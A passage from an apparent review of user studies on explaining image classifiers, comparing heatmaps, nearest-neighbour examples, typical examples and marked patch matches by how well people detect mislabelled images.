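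The heatmap that ignores the classifier also produced an odd result. On Dogs, its users rejected more of the wrong labels on unaltered pictures than any other group (46.18%), but they also accepted the fewest correct ones (71.17%). The researchers think people became suspicious of the labels because the maps looked so poor, covering the whole dog or irrelevant parts of the picture. Their d′ was about the same as with no explanation, so they had become more sceptical, which helps in a test with many wrong labels, but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 work on explaining vision models, tested a similar control map by having people predict the classifier's answers, and its users did worse than those with no explanation.

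### Automatic scores for heatmaps

Researchers often evaluate heatmaps by computer, without any users. Common scores start from a box that a person has drawn around the object. In the pointing game, a heatmap succeeds if its strongest point lies inside the box. A finer measure is intersection over union:

IoU = (area shared by the marked region and the box) / (area covered by either of them)

A third score counts a heatmap as successful if a box drawn around its marked region has an IoU above 0.5 with the human-drawn box.

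Nguyen and colleagues checked whether heatmaps with better scores led to more correct answers. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations were weak: 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for IoU and 0.15 for the third score. At 0.22, IoU accounts for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy. For GradCAM on Dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Users often answered correctly even when the heatmap missed most of the object.

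The analysis covers only correctly labelled pictures, because the human boxes mark the true object, so it cannot show whether a well-placed heatmap helps people catch errors. Also, only about two users in each group saw any given picture, which makes the accuracy for each picture very noisy and would by itself weaken any correlation. Still, there is good reason to expect a weak link, because finding the object is different from naming it. A heatmap squarely on the bee-eater would score perfectly in the pointing game whether the label was "bee-eater" or "lorikeet".

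*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) is a much larger test, on chest X-rays, of whether a heatmap's position helps to detect errors. It covers 303,768 decisions from each of two networks, at the hospital that supplied the training data and at two others. A program tried to detect errors from the network's confidence, with and without a measure of how strongly the heatmap was concentrated in a relevant region of the chest. The program was scored by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong decision as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Adding the heatmap measure never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. For one of the networks, the relation between the measure and correctness reversed from one hospital to another.

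No people took part, and a doctor might notice something in a heatmap that a single number leaves out. But the result supports the idea that knowing which parts of an image a network relies on helps little in judging whether its answer is right, at least once its confidence is known.

### Heatmaps added to similar images

People could still learn how a classifier works from heatmaps, even if heatmaps do not expose individual errors. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had a technical background, using the prediction task described earlier. Participants predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Half of them saw heatmaps, and the researchers independently varied whether participants saw the network's scores for the example images.

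People with heatmaps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = 0.045). The gain is less than one photograph out of 14. Showing the scores made no significant difference, and neither the heatmaps nor the scores made people more confident in their predictions.

Everyone in the study saw 12 similar training images with the network's results. The heatmaps appeared next to those images, and there was none for the photograph in question. The study therefore measured the effect of adding heatmaps to similar images, although it is often taken as evidence about heatmaps alone. It does not show whether heatmaps or similar images are better.

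Participants in all groups had trouble predicting the network's mistakes. They correctly predicted its answer for 79.4% of the photographs in which it correctly detected the animal, but for only 46.9% of those in which it detected an animal that was not there and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. (The paper's conclusion gives slightly higher figures for the mistakes, but still below 50%.) Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they had not fully balanced the order of the photographs, so the differences between kinds of photograph are only suggestive.

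The heatmaps did change what people noticed. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features that participants named as important to the network were things a map can point to, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% without heatmaps. Participants without heatmaps more often mentioned background or colours. If a network fails because a photograph is dark or blurred, a heatmap may direct attention away from the cause, since no particular group of pixels is responsible.

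### Which explanation people prefer

People favor similar images over heatmaps by a much larger margin when they simply choose the explanation they like better. In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues showed online participants an input, the network's label and two explanations, and asked which was better. They collected 4,970 choices from 455 people across images, text, sound recordings and heart traces. For small photographs from CIFAR-10, participants chose similar training images in 89.6% of the comparisons that included them. They chose the most popular heatmap, Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of GradCAM), in 50.8% of its comparisons and the least popular, SHAP, in 33.7%.

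This design has no wrong answers, because liking an explanation counts the same whether the label is true or false. The image network was also accurate enough that most of the labels were probably true. We therefore can't tell from this study whether anyone would have caught an error.

People can even prefer the less informative explanation. Jeyakumar and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane in the sky. A heatmap might mark the sky because the network relied on it. A person who would rather see the aeroplane marked may vote against the heatmap for this reason, although the network's reliance on the sky is what they need to know about. Similar images of aeroplanes in the sky look reasonable and hide the problem unless the user thinks to ask about the background.

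The researchers warn that their results show which explanations appeal to people without machine-learning knowledge, not that any method is superior. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, the explanation people preferred was not the one that best helped them recognise errors. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) proposes replacing people with a program that imitates their taste. Such a program could be fast and consistent, but it would have the same problem, because it would learn which explanations people like rather than which ones help them.

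### Later comparisons

Two later experiments measured decisions, and their results conflict. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022) had 501 people make decisions about mushrooms with an AI's help, where a mistake in real life could be fatal. Different groups saw GradCAM heatmaps, similar images, or concepts that parts of the network respond to. Similar images improved decisions the most. The effects varied from one mushroom to another, and explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or trust a right one.

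Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, found no such benefit with birds. Their 274 participants named the species in each of 12 photographs, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. Everyone had a reference picture of each species. The AI was right on seven of the 12 photographs, about as often as people were in pilot tests, so blindly following it was not a winning strategy. Besides a group with no explanation, one group saw SHAP heatmaps and another saw the two nearest training images. (A fourth group saw heatmaps laid over the similar images.)

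| Group | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Switched to the AI's answer when only the AI was right | Kept their own answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heatmap | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Two similar images | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |

The two explanation groups had practically the same final accuracy. People with similar images took the AI's good advice more often than people with heatmaps, but they also gave up more of their own right answers when the AI was wrong. The researchers found no evidence that any of the explanations helped people rely on the AI more appropriately than its suggestion alone did, although explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's answers easier to predict.

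Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement with the mushroom study. Casolin and colleagues searched the whole training set and left the labels off the similar images. Users could have noticed that the AI was wrong when a similar image showed another species, but only if they recognised that species from the reference pictures. Casolin and colleagues also summarise the mushroom study more narrowly than its main result, mentioning a benefit from similar images only for spotting wrong advice.

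More recent user studies have mostly tested other things. Ford and Keane compared two ways of choosing examples and had no heatmap group. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants saw a heatmap beside a picture with most of its pixels hidden and had to name the object. A heatmap can do well on this task by locating the object, as GradCAM could for the bee-eater, without revealing that the label is wrong. In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose which of two sets of computer-generated prototypes better matched a picture. One set was made for the classes the network favoured and the other for classes picked at random. Participants did not judge whether the network's label was right. Medical research has few tests of either kind, and *Deep Prototype Learning* found only two studies that had tested prototype explanations on people.

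## How examples from the predicted class make errors look correct

When a classifier mislabels a picture, a search confined to the predicted class returns the members of the wrong class that look most like the input. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class, and the user who judged the bee-eater saw the three lorikeets that the network placed closest to it. These pictures supported the wrong label better than typical lorikeets would have.

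### Why near examples are weak evidence

Suppose that one lorikeet photograph in a hundred looks enough like the bee-eater to persuade a user. Three photographs drawn at random would include a persuasive one only about 3% of the time. But 1,300 photographs would contain about 13, and the search will find some of them if the photographs it ranks as most similar also look similar to the user. A bird species in CUB has only about 30 training photographs, so the chance that at least one is persuasive would be about 26%. A larger training set therefore offers more persuasive examples for any label, whether it is right or wrong.

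How far persuasive examples should change a user's mind depends on how much more often they accompany right labels than wrong ones:

odds that the label is right = earlier odds × P(persuasive | right label) / P(persuasive | wrong label)

Users who mistake the nearest examples for a random sample of the class will be much more confident in the label than the evidence allows. In a hypothetical case, the nearest examples look persuasive for 95% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones. Seeing persuasive examples should then raise a user's confidence that the label is right from 50% to only 54%. If the examples were chosen at random from the class, the figures might be 60% and 10%, and persuasive examples would justify raising confidence to 86%.

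By the same arithmetic, if even the closest training pictures look wrong, the chance that the label is right falls from 50% to 20%, so near examples can help users reject errors. This may be why users shown similar images were the best of the five groups at rejecting easy errors on ImageNet, and why the advantage disappeared on dog breeds, where a convincing lookalike is nearly always available.

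The examples also don't provide an independent check on the label, because the search finds them using the same features that led the network to place the input among pictures of the wrong class. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues tested how well a bird classifier's features separate similar species. They took the nearest training picture from each probable species and chose the species whose picture was closest to the input by cosine similarity. This gave the right species for only 60.20% of the test pictures, although the classifier itself was right for 85.83%. A separate program trained to compare pairs of pictures reached 87.72% on the same task. The pictures therefore contained enough information to tell the species apart, but closeness in the classifier's feature space was a poor guide to the right species.

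### Ratings of mislabelled digits

Ford, Kenny and Keane looked for the effect in two experiments with 349 people in total (*Play MNIST For Me!*, 2020). They used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images. Participants saw a digit, the network's label for it and training digits that a twin system had selected, then rated how correct the label was. Comparison groups rated the labels without seeing the training digits.

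In both experiments, similar examples made wrong labels seem more correct. A 2021 article by Kenny, Ford, Quinn and Keane also reports user studies with MNIST.

According to the summary of that article in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022), people who saw examples still recognised the errors as wrong but viewed them as "less incorrect", while their judgements of correct labels did not change. The examples therefore narrowed the gap between right and wrong labels, which is the opposite of what an aid to checking should do. The unchanged ratings for correct labels are less informative than they look, because adults recognise a correctly labelled 7 at once and probably rate it near the top of the scale with or without help. The experiments also come from one research group and use one collection of digits and one way of choosing examples, so they confirm each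 other less than independent studies would.

Ford, Kenny and Keane also varied how often the classifier was wrong. Once the error rate went above about 4%, or one label in 25, people trusted the classifier less and rated it as less correct and less reasonable overall. Kenny, the first author of the 2021 article, says in his summary of it that the examples did not affect trust. People can evidently judge a particular mistake less harshly without thinking better of the classifier that made it.

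### Persuasion or a fair view of the mistake

Examples may raise people's ratings of a wrong label without convincing them that it is correct. Suppose a person sees a 6 that looks like a 0, with the network's label "0" and several training zeros of the same odd shape. They may conclude that the label is wrong but the mistake was understandable, and rate the label a little higher for that reason. They have learned something true about the network and would still reject the label.

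In a 2023 study by Kenny and colleagues, 163 people rated the wrong labels a network had given to 24 ImageNet pictures. For seven pictures, the average rating was above 2 on a five-point scale. One showed a pot pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". When the researchers marked the matching part of the example, ratings for such pictures rose further in one of the two sets of pictures. The researchers acknowledge that making a wrong label seem less wrong may raise ethical concerns, but they respond that some pictures can plausibly carry more than one label. Someone who notices that the network was responding to the lemons has good reason to rate "lemon" more highly.

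This explanation is convincing for the pot pie, because the picture does contain lemons and the official label names only one of the things in it. It may not hold for the rest of the group, because the researchers found the ambiguous pictures by looking for wrong labels that participants had rated relatively highly, and all the participants had seen examples. A picture could have entered the group because its label was defensible or because the examples had made an indefensible label look good. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would need to ask people who had seen no examples which labels could reasonably apply to each picture.

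A wrong label is harder to defend as partly correct when the image shows a digit or a bird. A bee-eater is not partly a lorikeet, and a photograph of one tern species does not also show another. If the picture is too unclear for anyone to be sure, the fair response is to doubt the label rather than agree with it.

The more generous view of an error matters in practice if it changes the user's decision. With familiar digits it probably changes very few decisions, since people still recognised the errors as wrong. With unaltered pictures of dog breeds, users in the lorikeet study accepted more of the wrong labels when they saw similar images than when they saw only the confidence score. Those users didn't have lifelong knowledge of the breeds. An example that only makes a mistake seem more reasonable to people who recognise it may be enough to stop other people from noticing the mistake.

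This effect is not inevitable, since similar images improved people's decisions in Humer and colleagues' mushroom experiment. To keep that benefit, designers can change how examples are chosen, and researchers have tested two such changes with people.

### One example from each probable class

The most direct change is to show examples from several classes instead of only the predicted one. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues still showed five examples, but took one from each of the five species that the classifier ranked as most probable.

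For example, a classifier given one of their pictures, of a lazuli bunting, assigned "indigo bunting" a probability of 57%, "blue grosbeak" 24% and "lazuli bunting" 16%, with two other species close to zero. A user shown five examples of the predicted species would see only indigo buntings, but one example from each probable species would include a lazuli bunting, and the user could see that it matched better.

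According to its published accuracy, one of the bird classifiers ranked the right species first for 85.86% of the test pictures and among its top five for 97.48%. The right species was therefore among the five for about 82% of the classifier's errors (11.62 of 14.14 points). In the remaining errors, roughly one in five, all the examples belong to wrong species, and the user has to reject a label without seeing the right one. Showing examples from only the top two species would include the right one for about half of the errors.

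The user study used 300 correctly labelled and 300 mislabelled bird pictures. The labels came from a more accurate system that combined the original classifier with the pair-comparing program and was right 88.59% of the time on the full test set. Each user judged 30 pictures. One group of 33 users saw five examples of the predicted species, and another group of 27 saw one example from each of five species. The paper's appendix gives 35 and 25 users, but the groups' totals of 990 and 810 answers, at 30 per user, fit 33 and 27. All the users were lay volunteers from the researchers' university.

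| Examples shown | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels accepted | Published accuracy | Accuracy with half the labels wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 22.28% | 90.99% | 54.55% | 56.6% | 0.58 | −1.05 |
| One from each of five species | 49.31% | 79.78% | 64.58% | 64.5% | 0.82 | −0.43 |

Users who saw examples from only the predicted species accepted more than three quarters of the wrong labels, in line with the 81.5% that the 2022 bird study had found for similar images. Overall, they accepted about 84% of labels, although only 47% were correct. Showing examples from several species more than doubled the share of wrong labels that users rejected, but it also raised the share of correct labels they rejected from one in eleven to about one in five.

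The published accuracy gain of ten percentage points is slightly too large. By chance, the group with examples from one species saw more wrong labels than right ones (525 against 465), which lowered the accuracy of people who accepted nearly every label. The other group had an almost even split. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels in both groups, the gain would have been about eight points. That is still unlikely to be due to chance, because the changes in error detection and in acceptance of correct labels are both more than three times their standard errors, as estimated from the published spread between users.

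The last two columns measure users' ability to tell right labels from wrong ones and, separately, their tendency to say Yes. Their ability improved, and they became much less inclined to say Yes, though they still leaned that way. These are rough values, calculated from each group's average rates.

Both changes contributed to the higher accuracy, and the bell-curve model gives an idea of how much. Suppose users had become as cautious as the second group without getting any better at judging labels. They would then have a d′ of 0.58 and a c of −0.43:

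acceptance of correct labels: z(H) = d′/2 − c = 0.29 + 0.43 = 0.72, so H ≈ 76%

acceptance of wrong labels: z(F) = −d′/2 − c = −0.29 + 0.43 = 0.14, so F ≈ 56%

With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, accuracy would be about 60%, compared with 56.6% for the first group, so caution alone accounts for nearly half of the eight-point gain. If the calculation starts with the improvement in skill instead, caution accounts for about two thirds. Telling participants that half the labels were wrong might have produced much of the gain from caution without changing the examples.

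The improvement in skill may come from being able to compare species. A user who sees five Caspian terns has to decide whether the input looks enough like a Caspian tern, without knowing how similar terns of different species can be. A user who sees one tern from each of five species can see how similar they are and judge which one the input resembles most. The other four species also give the user a reason to doubt a correct label, since they are shown because the classifier rated them as likely.

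But the experiment both added examples of four other species and cut the number of examples of the predicted species from five to one. Some of the lost confidence in correct labels could come from seeing only one picture that supports them. Testing a group that saw only one example of the predicted species would have shown how much. The study also had no group without examples, so although one set of examples beat the other, we don't know whether either was better than none.

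Nguyen and colleagues warn that the wider choice of examples could lower users' confidence enough to harm decisions, particularly urgent ones. At the system's real accuracy of 88.59%, correct labels are also so common that the extra false alarms would outweigh the extra errors caught.

### Typical members instead of near ones

The other change still takes all the examples from the predicted class but no longer chooses the ones most like the input. Suppose a class has training images at 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line, with its typical member at 0, and the network wrongly assigns an input at 5 to this class. The two nearest images, at 3 and 4, make the label look reasonable, while the two most typical, at 0 and 1, make it obvious that the input does not belong.

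In 2025, Ford and Keane built a method on this idea, called feature-guided neighbor selection, and applied it to handwritten Kannada digits. They drew partly on earlier work by Delaney and colleagues, who had asked people to explain misclassified images by editing them. People often made larger changes than software did, and their edited images looked more like typical members of a class.

The method works as follows:

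1. For each training digit, the software finds the patches that matter most to the label. It uses LIME, a technique that hides different combinations of patches and records how the network's answer changes.
2. It pools the results from 1,000 digits of each class and keeps the patches that recur in the same places.
3. It neutralises each remaining patch across many digits of the class and discards those that hardly affect the network's confidence.
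4. It groups similar patches, keeps the most important one from each of seven groups, and drops any that nearly duplicate another.
5. It makes a prototype of each class by taking the median brightness of every pixel over all the class's training digits.
6. For a new digit, it compares training digits of the predicted class with the prototype, looking only at the selected patches, and shows the three that differ from it least.

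The score in the last step is

L = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

where N is a candidate training digit and P the prototype. Mᵢ is a mask, an image with 1 for every pixel inside patch i and 0 everywhere else, so that multiplying by it pixel by pixel (⊙) removes all differences outside the patch. The candidates with the lowest L become the examples.

The formula does not include the new digit. Ford and Keane describe ranking all the training digits in the predicted class, which would give every input with the same predicted label the same three examples. The software could instead score only a shortlist of neighbours, so the input would affect the choice indirectly. Either way, the examples serve more as prototypes than as similar images. They show the user what the class usually looks like, but very little about why the network put this digit in it.

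Measurements on 50 correctly labelled and 50 mislabelled digits confirmed that the rule worked as intended. The examples it chose were on average about 40% farther from the input than ordinary nearest neighbours (6.87 against 4.92) and about 25% closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

Ford and Keane picked six Kannada digits that the network often confuses. In the user study, 98 people first saw samples of the Kannada digits and then judged 36 labels, half of which were wrong. One group saw typical examples, and the other saw nearest neighbours from a twin system.

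| Measure | Nearest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rated correctness of wrong labels (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rated correctness of correct labels (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Labels judged accurately | 65% | 70% |
| Labels judged inaccurately | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.68 s | 12.93 s |

Typical examples lowered the ratings of wrong labels and left those of correct labels almost unchanged (p = 0.003 for the difference between the two effects). The gap between the average ratings of correct and wrong labels grew from 1.52 to 1.84 points. These results look more like an improvement in telling correct labels from wrong ones than a general increase in suspicion, which should have lowered the ratings of correct labels too. In the bird study, acceptance of correct labels did fall. However, d′ cannot be calculated from the paper's combined accuracy figures.

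People also worked about 18% faster, so their better results did not come from studying the digits for longer. Ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so people either didn't notice the improvement or didn't credit the examples with it. Both groups found the examples more helpful for correct labels, where they needed them least, than for wrong ones.

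Even with the better examples, wrong labels received an average rating of 2.49, close to the middle of the scale, so many participants were apparently unsure about errors. Because everyone saw examples of some kind, the study doesn't establish whether typical examples help people or only avoid the harm that near ones do. The second is a serious possibility, since near examples in the MNIST experiments raised the ratings of wrong labels even among people who knew the digits well.

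Typical examples could also make the correct label for an unusual picture look wrong. For the partly hidden African hunting dogs in the lorikeet study, a standard photo of the animal might have helped less than the close-up did. The Kannada digit study was poorly suited to revealing this problem because its images were clean and centred, with much less variation of this kind.

Ford and Keane caution that their method may work less well on natural photographs, where regions and prototypes are harder to define. The median of several thousand centred digits is a recognisable digit, but 30 terns photographed in flight and on beaches from every angle would produce a blur. Designers would need another way to decide which tern is typical. Even then, typical members of two neighbouring species can look almost the same to someone who has never learned the difference, a problem that users in the bird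 study could not overcome.

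## Similar images with the matching parts marked

A user who has never learned how two species of tern differ may look at the wrong part of a photograph, however good the examples are. Marks on the matching parts show the user where to look. They also let the user check more of the classifier's evidence. If the marks match one patch of sky with another, for instance, the user has a reason to doubt the label.

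### How the software matches patches

Nguyen and colleagues (2022) built two classifiers that mark the matching parts of images. Both start with an ordinary search for the 50 training pictures closest to the input as a whole. They then compare the input with each picture patch by patch, rerank the 50, and choose the label by a vote among the top 20.

The patches come from the network's last layer, which holds a seven-by-seven grid of positions, each with a list of 2,048 numbers. The network normally averages the 49 lists into one, but before averaging, each list represents roughly one square of the picture.

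The classifier called CHM-Corr scores a training picture in four steps:

1. A separate network, trained to find corresponding points in two photographs, finds a partner in the training picture for each of the input's 49 patches.
2. The software compares each input patch with the averaged features of the whole training picture and drops the patches that have little in common with it.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between each remaining patch and its partner.
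4. It adds up the five highest similarities.

The other classifier, EMD-Corr, compares patches before it pairs them. It computes the cosine distance for all 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible pairs and gives every patch a weight for its importance. It then treats the weights in the input as piles of earth to be moved onto the patches of the training picture, and looks for the cheapest way to move them:

cost = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ

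Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between input patch i and training patch j in feature space, and fᵢⱼ is the amount of earth that moves from i to j. Moving earth between similar patches adds little to the total, so the largest flows usually connect patches that match well. EMD-Corr keeps the five pairs with the largest flows.

The training pictures on the screen come from the predicted class, and boxes mark five pairs of matching parts in each. In preliminary tests, nine or more pairs made the display too crowded, and three gave too little information. The boxes show real evidence, because the software uses only these five pairs when it reorders the pictures. Users can't see how the software chose the original 50 pictures, and they can't see most of the 20 used in the vote.

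The matching has drawbacks. CHM-Corr labelled 83.27% of the bird pictures correctly, compared with 85.46% for a vote among plain neighbours. Reordering the neighbours took about seven seconds per bird picture, according to the 2022 paper's appendix. The boxes also don't always fall where a birdwatcher would look, and some contain only background. When the researchers made CHM-Corr use five standard body parts, such as the beak and the tail, its accuracy fell to 81.54%.

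### Marked matches on bird photographs

After exclusions, the user study had 709 lay participants, of whom 355 judged bird pictures and 354 judged ImageNet pictures. Each person accepted or rejected 30 labels, about half of which were wrong. Everyone in the bird group saw six pictures of the predicted species before each question.

Each collection had six groups of about 60 people. One group saw only the label and its confidence score, and another saw plain neighbours. The other four saw the pictures chosen by CHM-Corr or EMD-Corr, with or without the boxes. The last two columns of the table give d′ (the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones) and c (negative for a leaning towards Yes), calculated from each group's average rates on birds.

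| What users saw | Accuracy | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.50% | 41.22% | 89.78% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Plain neighbours | 64.75% | 33.22% | 96.27% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| CHM-Corr pictures, no boxes | 65.72% | 38.78% | 92.67% | 1.17 | −0.87 |
| CHM-Corr pictures, boxes | 69.72% | 53.45% | 85.99% | 1.17 | −0.50 |
| EMD-Corr pictures, no boxes | 64.12% | 35.37% | 92.88% | 1.09 | −0.92 |
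| EMD-Corr pictures, boxes | 67.64% | 50.34% | 84.94% | 1.04 | −0.51 |

Both groups with boxes were significantly more accurate than every group without them (p < 0.05). The groups with no explanation and with plain neighbours judged other classifiers' labels on different pictures, so the fairest comparisons are between the same classifier's pictures with and without boxes. For CHM-Corr, the boxes raised accuracy by four percentage points and the share of wrong labels that participants rejected by almost 15 points.

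But the boxes also made users reject more of the correct labels, and d′, which measures how well people tell right labels from wrong ones, did not improve with either classifier. Users became more cautious about accepting labels, which raises accuracy in a test where half the labels are wrong and most users say Yes too readily. With about 1,800 answers per group, though, a true difference in d′ of 0.2 could go unnoticed. The high d′ for plain neighbours is even less reliable, because users who saw them accepted nearly every correct label, and at such extreme rates d′ depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption.

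Nguyen and colleagues give several reasons why users rejected more labels. One is that CHM-Corr and EMD-Corr choose more varied images. Plain neighbours resemble the input as whole pictures, while a varied set is more likely to include a bird that visibly differs from it. In one case, both the plain-neighbour classifier and CHM-Corr mislabelled a Sayornis, a kind of flycatcher, as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four users shown plain neighbours accepted the label, and all three shown CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it. Across the whole study, though, variety can explain only a small part of the effect. Users rejected 33.22% of wrong labels with plain neighbours, 38.78% with CHM-Corr's pictures without boxes, and 53.45% with the boxes added.

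The researchers also suspect that boxes on background or uninformative patches made people doubt the classifier. This fits the unchanged d′. If CHM-Corr matches background patches for both right and wrong labels, a user who rejects every label with such boxes will catch errors but also reject correct labels. Users also rejected correct labels when the input image hid a distinguishing feature, such as a field sparrow's belly stripes.

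Boxes helped users least with high-confidence errors, which a confidence score would not flag either. When CHM-Corr gave a wrong label with a confidence of at least 75%, users rejected it 16% of the time with boxes and 5% without, though each rate is based on only about 55 answers. When its confidence in a wrong label was below 35%, users rejected the label 77% of the time with boxes and 58% without.

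In a follow-up study, *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) recruited 18 people with machine-learning expertise, mostly students, who made 1,400 decisions about CHM-Corr's bird labels. Some saw the usual boxes, while others could also select patches of the input and see the classifier's new output. In one example, CHM-Corr used only patches from a cardinal's body and labelled it a summer tanager, but it classified the bird correctly after the user added the beak.

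Users were 72.68% accurate with fixed boxes and 73.57% accurate with the interactive version, not a significant difference. Both groups rejected about 60% of the wrong labels. In the interactive group, people rejected a wrong label 65% of the time if their choice of patches led the classifier to the right answer, but only 53% of the time if the classifier kept making the same mistake. The researchers suggest that people find an answer more credible when it stays the same under such a test, even if it is wrong. They also note that most of the birds were large and centred, so users had little to correct.

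### Marked matches on everyday objects

On ImageNet, the group with no explanation was the most accurate, at 81.56%, and the group shown plain neighbours was the least accurate, at 75.76%. Adding boxes made no significant difference. Accuracy went from 77.56% to 77.23% with CHM-Corr's pictures and from 77.72% to 78.87% with EMD-Corr's. People already know what most of these objects look like, so they have less need for a box to find the relevant part. When a tow truck was labelled "cab", everyone without an explanation rejected the label. One of the two people who saw EMD-Corr's pictures without boxes accepted it, as did two of the four who saw them with boxes.

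The 2023 experiment by Kenny and colleagues tested explanations that box a single matching region in ImageNet pictures. The software first finds the region of the input that most supports the label. It then searches the 50 nearest training pictures for the region with the most similar features, considering only regions that matter to the network's answer for the training picture they come from. The user sees the input and one training picture, each with a box around the matching region.

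Each of the 163 participants rated the correctness of 24 wrong labels on the five-point scale, 12 with a box and 12 without. Participants were split into two groups, and the pictures that had boxes for one group had none for the other. Eight correct labels served as attention checks, so the study doesn't show whether boxes help people accept correct labels.

The first significant result is hard to interpret because it compares ratings of different pictures. With boxes, participants rated the wrong labels 1.93 on average in one half of the pictures and 1.77 in the other (p = 0.03). The researchers note that the first half received higher ratings in general.

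They then looked separately at the labels that people had rated as partly correct, such as "lemon" for the pot pie. For four such pictures in one half, the box raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04. The p-value was 0.036 in a one-tailed test, which counts only a change in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.07. The researchers also chose these pictures after seeing the ratings. They report no comparable change for the three ambiguous pictures in the other half, or for labels that people confidently rated as wrong. The evidence that a box changes judgements of everyday objects is therefore limited to an increase of about 0.2 points on four pictures.

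The direction of the change is plausible because the effect of a box should depend on what is inside it. A box on the lemons supports the label, but other boxes can count against it. Kenny and colleagues show a zebra that a network labelled "fence". The marked regions link the grass and the blue background to training pictures of fences, which gives a user who sees them a good reason to reject the label. The experiment did not test whether people use marks in this way.

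### Classifiers that reason from parts

CHM-Corr searches the training pictures again for each input, while a part-prototype classifier learns a fixed set of image parts during training and compares every input with them. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, describes the first of these networks, ProtoPNet, from 2019. ProtoPNet's explanations take the form "this part of the picture looks like that part of a training picture".

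ProtoPNet stores each prototype as a list of numbers and compares it with the list at every position in the input's grid. It keeps the best match for each prototype and adds the results:

score of a class = Σₖ wₖ · maxᵤ similarity(zᵤ, pₖ)

Here zᵤ is the list at position u, pₖ is prototype k, and wₖ is that prototype's non-negative weight for the class. During training, the network first learns its features and prototypes together, then replaces each prototype with the list for the nearest patch in the training pictures, and finally adjusts the weights. The replacement links each prototype to a piece of a real photograph that a user can look at.

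Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and a related model, ProtoTree, on bird images, with 50 people in each study. ProtoTree classifies an image through a series of questions about whether a part is present, and each answer determines the next question. The full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so the researchers simplified them. For ProtoPNet, they removed the scores and weights and shuffled the prototypes, according to the supplementary material for *HIVE*. For ProtoTree, participants in the four-way task answered only the last two questions.

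| Task | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels judged correct (one label shown) | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong labels judged correct (one label shown) | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct label picked from four | 54.5% | 33.8% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong labels with either classifier. In the four-way task, which used only pictures that the classifiers had labelled correctly, people chose the wrong option almost half the time with ProtoPNet and about two thirds of the time with ProtoTree. People who saw GradCAM heatmaps in the same task chose the right option for 71.2% of correctly labelled pictures. Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so general trouble with decision trees does not explain ProtoTree's poor result.

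*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations based on image parts to networks that others have already trained. In an ordinary network, one number in the feature list can respond to several unrelated things. EPIC recombines the numbers so that each responds to something more specific, and reverses the change in the final step so that the network's answers stay the same. It then shows the training pictures that activate each important number most strongly, with boxes around the relevant parts.

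For each image collection, 60 people judged whether 20 labels each were correct. On ImageNet, they recognised 63.7% of the correct labels as correct and 44.7% of the wrong ones as wrong. On birds, they recognised 61.1% of the correct labels and 29.4% of the wrong ones, which means they accepted wrong labels more often (70.6%) than correct ones. The bird explanations therefore gave people no usable sign of which labels were right, which is worse than the difficulty in spotting errors that the researchers describe. In a second study, people saw explanations for the network's two most likely classes and were asked which one it had predicted. They were right 55.0% of the time on birds and 56.8% on ImageNet, compared with 50% for guessing.

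These studies show that people given part explanations still accept many errors. None of the studies included a group that saw the same training pictures without marks, so they can't isolate the effect of the marks.

### Whether people see the same match

A marked pair is useful only if the user can see what the two patches have in common. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between people's ratings of how similar the parts looked and ProtoTree's own scores. They also found no sign that people rated ProtoPNet's matches higher when the network did.

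The participants used the explanations as intended, but their judgments of similarity differed from the network's. On a four-point scale, they rated the similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes at 2.9 on average when they judged the class correct, and about 2.0 when they judged it incorrect.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked the question more directly in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They criticised the earlier study for its rating scales and for marking regions with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird even when the network was responding to the background. Their displays outlined the region where the network had responded most strongly. Online workers saw two matched pairs at a time and chose the pair whose regions were more similar. They could also choose both pairs or neither.

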